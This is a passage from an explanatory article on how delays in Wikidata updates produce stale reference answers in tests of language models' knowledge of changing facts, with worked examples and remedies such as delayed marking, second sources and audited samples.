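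$$s = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{(c_1 - c_2) + (o_2 - o_1)} = \frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.90} \approx 3.2\%$$

When facts change once every four years, a mean update delay of 47 days leaves about 3% of them out of date at any given time. This can reverse the ranking of the two models because they differ by only three points on the other facts. If they differed by 20 points, about 18% of the facts would have to be out of date to reverse the ranking.

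The example also favours a reversal because the older model's training data must be recent. The model is wrong on 8% of the other facts, so at most 8% of those can have changed since its cutoff. With one change in four years, that puts the cutoff no more than about six and a half months before the test. A model with an older cutoff would score lower because it would also miss many changes that Wikidata has already recorded. Lag is therefore most likely to mislead when a test compares a system with search to a model trained very recently, or when it covers obscure subjects whose values stay stale for years.

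The results for PAT-Questions contain a rough real-world version of this effect. Meem and colleagues marked GPT-3.5's answers against the values of December 2023 and those of December 2021, which is like using a database that is two years behind:

| GPT-3.5, single-hop questions | December 2023 values | December 2021 values |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 11.7% | 13.6% |
| With web search | 15.5% | 14.8% |
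| Advantage of search | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

Scoring against the old values reduced the apparent benefit of search by about two thirds. Search still scored higher than memory. With scores this low, much of the outcome depends on how well the search worked. On multi-hop questions, where search did worse than memory anyway, both scores were slightly higher when measured against the old values.

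### Correct answers labelled as irrelevant

DyKnow labels an answer by comparing it with the current and earlier values in Wikidata, so a value that no editor has entered yet isn't on the list. Suppose that in the first week of January 2023, Ronaldo's item still gave Manchester United as his current club, although he had signed for Al Nassr:

| Model's answer | DyKnow's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
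| Al Nassr | Irrelevant | Correct |
| Manchester United | Correct | Outdated |
| Juventus | Outdated | Outdated |
| Benfica | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

When Wikidata is out of date, DyKnow labels the current answer irrelevant, the same label it gives an invented one. In the test of 2,000 facts, this would happen to all 95 new values that the model with search gave. If its other mistakes were all people who never held the post, DyKnow would label 193 of its answers irrelevant, although nearly half of those would be correct. The older model would have at most 160 irrelevant answers. A reader would conclude that the model with search makes up more names, when it makes up fewer.

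The label can also help find stale values. When a system with search gives a name that isn't in Wikidata's list, the name may be new. An evaluator should look at these answers first.

### Why tests of recent changes suffer most

A test of recent changes concentrates on the period that editors are still catching up with. If changes are spread evenly over the last $W$ days and each takes $D$ days to enter, the share that Wikidata still lacks is

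$$\frac{D}{W} \quad \text{for } D \le W$$

If Wikidata records changes 30 days late, it lacks about 3% of the changes from the past two and a half years but a third of those from the past three months. An evaluator who collects recent changes from the news and looks up the answers in Wikidata would get a stale reference answer for each missing change.

If an evaluator uses Wikidata itself to find facts that have changed, a change that nobody has entered doesn't produce a question. *AKEW* used start times in its snapshot to find facts that had changed since 1 April 2021, and took the latest value as the current one. If a club appointed a coach in 2022 and another in August 2023, and editors hadn't yet entered the second, the first would appear in the test as the current coach. Selecting facts that have changed also favours facts that change often, so $r$ is higher than in a general test. For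 facts that change every year, a delay of 30 days makes about 8% of the answers stale instead of 2%.

Unrecorded changes also skew the test. Editors presumably record changes to famous subjects sooner, so famous subjects dominate the most recent part of the test. Facts whose changes haven't been recorded may end up in the comparison group of supposedly unchanged facts, where a model loses marks for giving the correct, current answer.

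*MQuAKE* (2023), another test of editing facts in models, reduced these problems by using six kinds of fact, such as head of government, where an edit was most likely to reflect a real change. The researchers chose them by hand after comparing snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023 and finding that most differences were reclassifications, such as listing the French *Encyclopédie* as a written work instead of an encyclopedia. Editors probably update these six quickly, but a test limited to them can't show how well models follow changes in less prominent posts.

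### Waiting before marking

The easiest remedy is to wait before marking the answers. The evaluator stores the model's answers on the day of the test, waits a month for editors to update Wikidata, and then runs the query with the test date in place of `NOW()`. If an editor has added a change with a start time before the test, the query returns the new value. This method requires accurate start times, and a person still has to check undated changes.

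If editors record every change after 20 days, waiting a month removes all the stale values. But in the earlier example, where one change in ten takes 300 days, waiting a month only lowers the stale share from 2.2% to 1.8%, because most stale values come from changes that editors overlooked, and those are still missing a month later.

An evaluator could also exclude any fact whose value changed in the past month. This gives editors time to finish a partial update or undo vandalism, but it doesn't detect real-world changes that nobody has entered. It also removes the newest facts, so it is a poor choice for testing recent knowledge.

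### A second source

Comparing Wikidata with another source can reveal overlooked changes. Zhu and colleagues did this by hand for *EvolveBench*, which uses 31 December 2024 as its current date. Where Wikidata lacked the latest value, they took it from the subject's Wikipedia page. For athletes, they used career records from Sofascore, a sports statistics site, because Wikidata's dates were often inaccurate and a loan to another club could make a player's entries "chaotic".

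Sofascore is better than Wikipedia for checking whether Wikidata's values are stale, because Wikidata and Wikipedia copy from each other. Suppose 5% of Wikidata's values are stale and the second source is out of date on 10% of the facts. If the two go out of date independently, both are stale on 0.5% of facts. If the second source is stale wherever Wikidata is, comparing them finds none of the stale values. Official websites and specialist databases are probably closer to being independent of Wikidata, but someone has to find the right one for each property.

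The check can be partly automatic. *Deep Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes earlier work that extracts current facts from websites and text to use as a reference, and other work that has people confirm which facts are outdated. A program that reads web pages also makes mistakes, so it is safer to have it flag disagreements than overwrite Wikidata's values.

### Human review of disagreements

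The models can serve as a second source too. In the test of 2,000 facts, the model with search disagreed with Wikidata 193 times. A person who looks up those 193 facts finds that the model was right on 95. Crediting these answers raises its score from 90.4% to 95.1%, close to the true 95.0%.

Reviewing each model's disagreements with Wikidata separately leaves the older model's score too high. The older model was wrong in all 160 of its disagreements, so its score stays at 92.0% after the review.

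The evaluator should therefore correct the reference answers and rescore every model. The 193 lookups reveal 98 of the 100 stale values, including three where the model with search gave some other wrong answer. With those corrected, the older model scores at most 87.5%, close to its true 87.4%. One good system with search can find most of the stale values in the test. But if that system copies from Wikidata, its answers match the stale values and the review misses them.

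### Correction from an audited sample

A random sample can find errors that every model shares with Wikidata. The evaluator picks $m$ facts, looks up their real values and marks the model's stored answers to them twice. Let $x_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ matches Wikidata and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_i^*$ be the same for the real value. The corrected score is

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{measured score} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i^* - x_i)$$

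If 5% of values are stale, a sample of 200 audited facts will contain about ten stale ones. On average, the correction adds 4.7 points to the score of the model with search and subtracts 4.6 from the older model's. With so few stale values to base the correction on, each corrected score has a margin of error of about three points either way. The corrected gap between the models is 7.6 points, with a margin of nearly six, which is just enough to rank them correctly. Auditing 1,000 facts would reduce the margin for each model to a little over one point.

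An evaluator with less time can audit a larger share of the facts that are likely to be stale than of the rest. These include facts on rarely edited items and facts about officeholders who have served unusually long. The evaluator then needs to weight the sample. If they check one in two of the risky facts and one in 20 of the rest, each risky fact checked should count as two and each of the others as 20.

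*Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that most research on knowledge graph quality focuses on identifying reliable sources and documenting how data enters the graph. An audit for lag has to check the value itself, because an outdated value can have an excellent reference. For example, a 2021 announcement of a chief executive's appointment is still genuine after that person has left.
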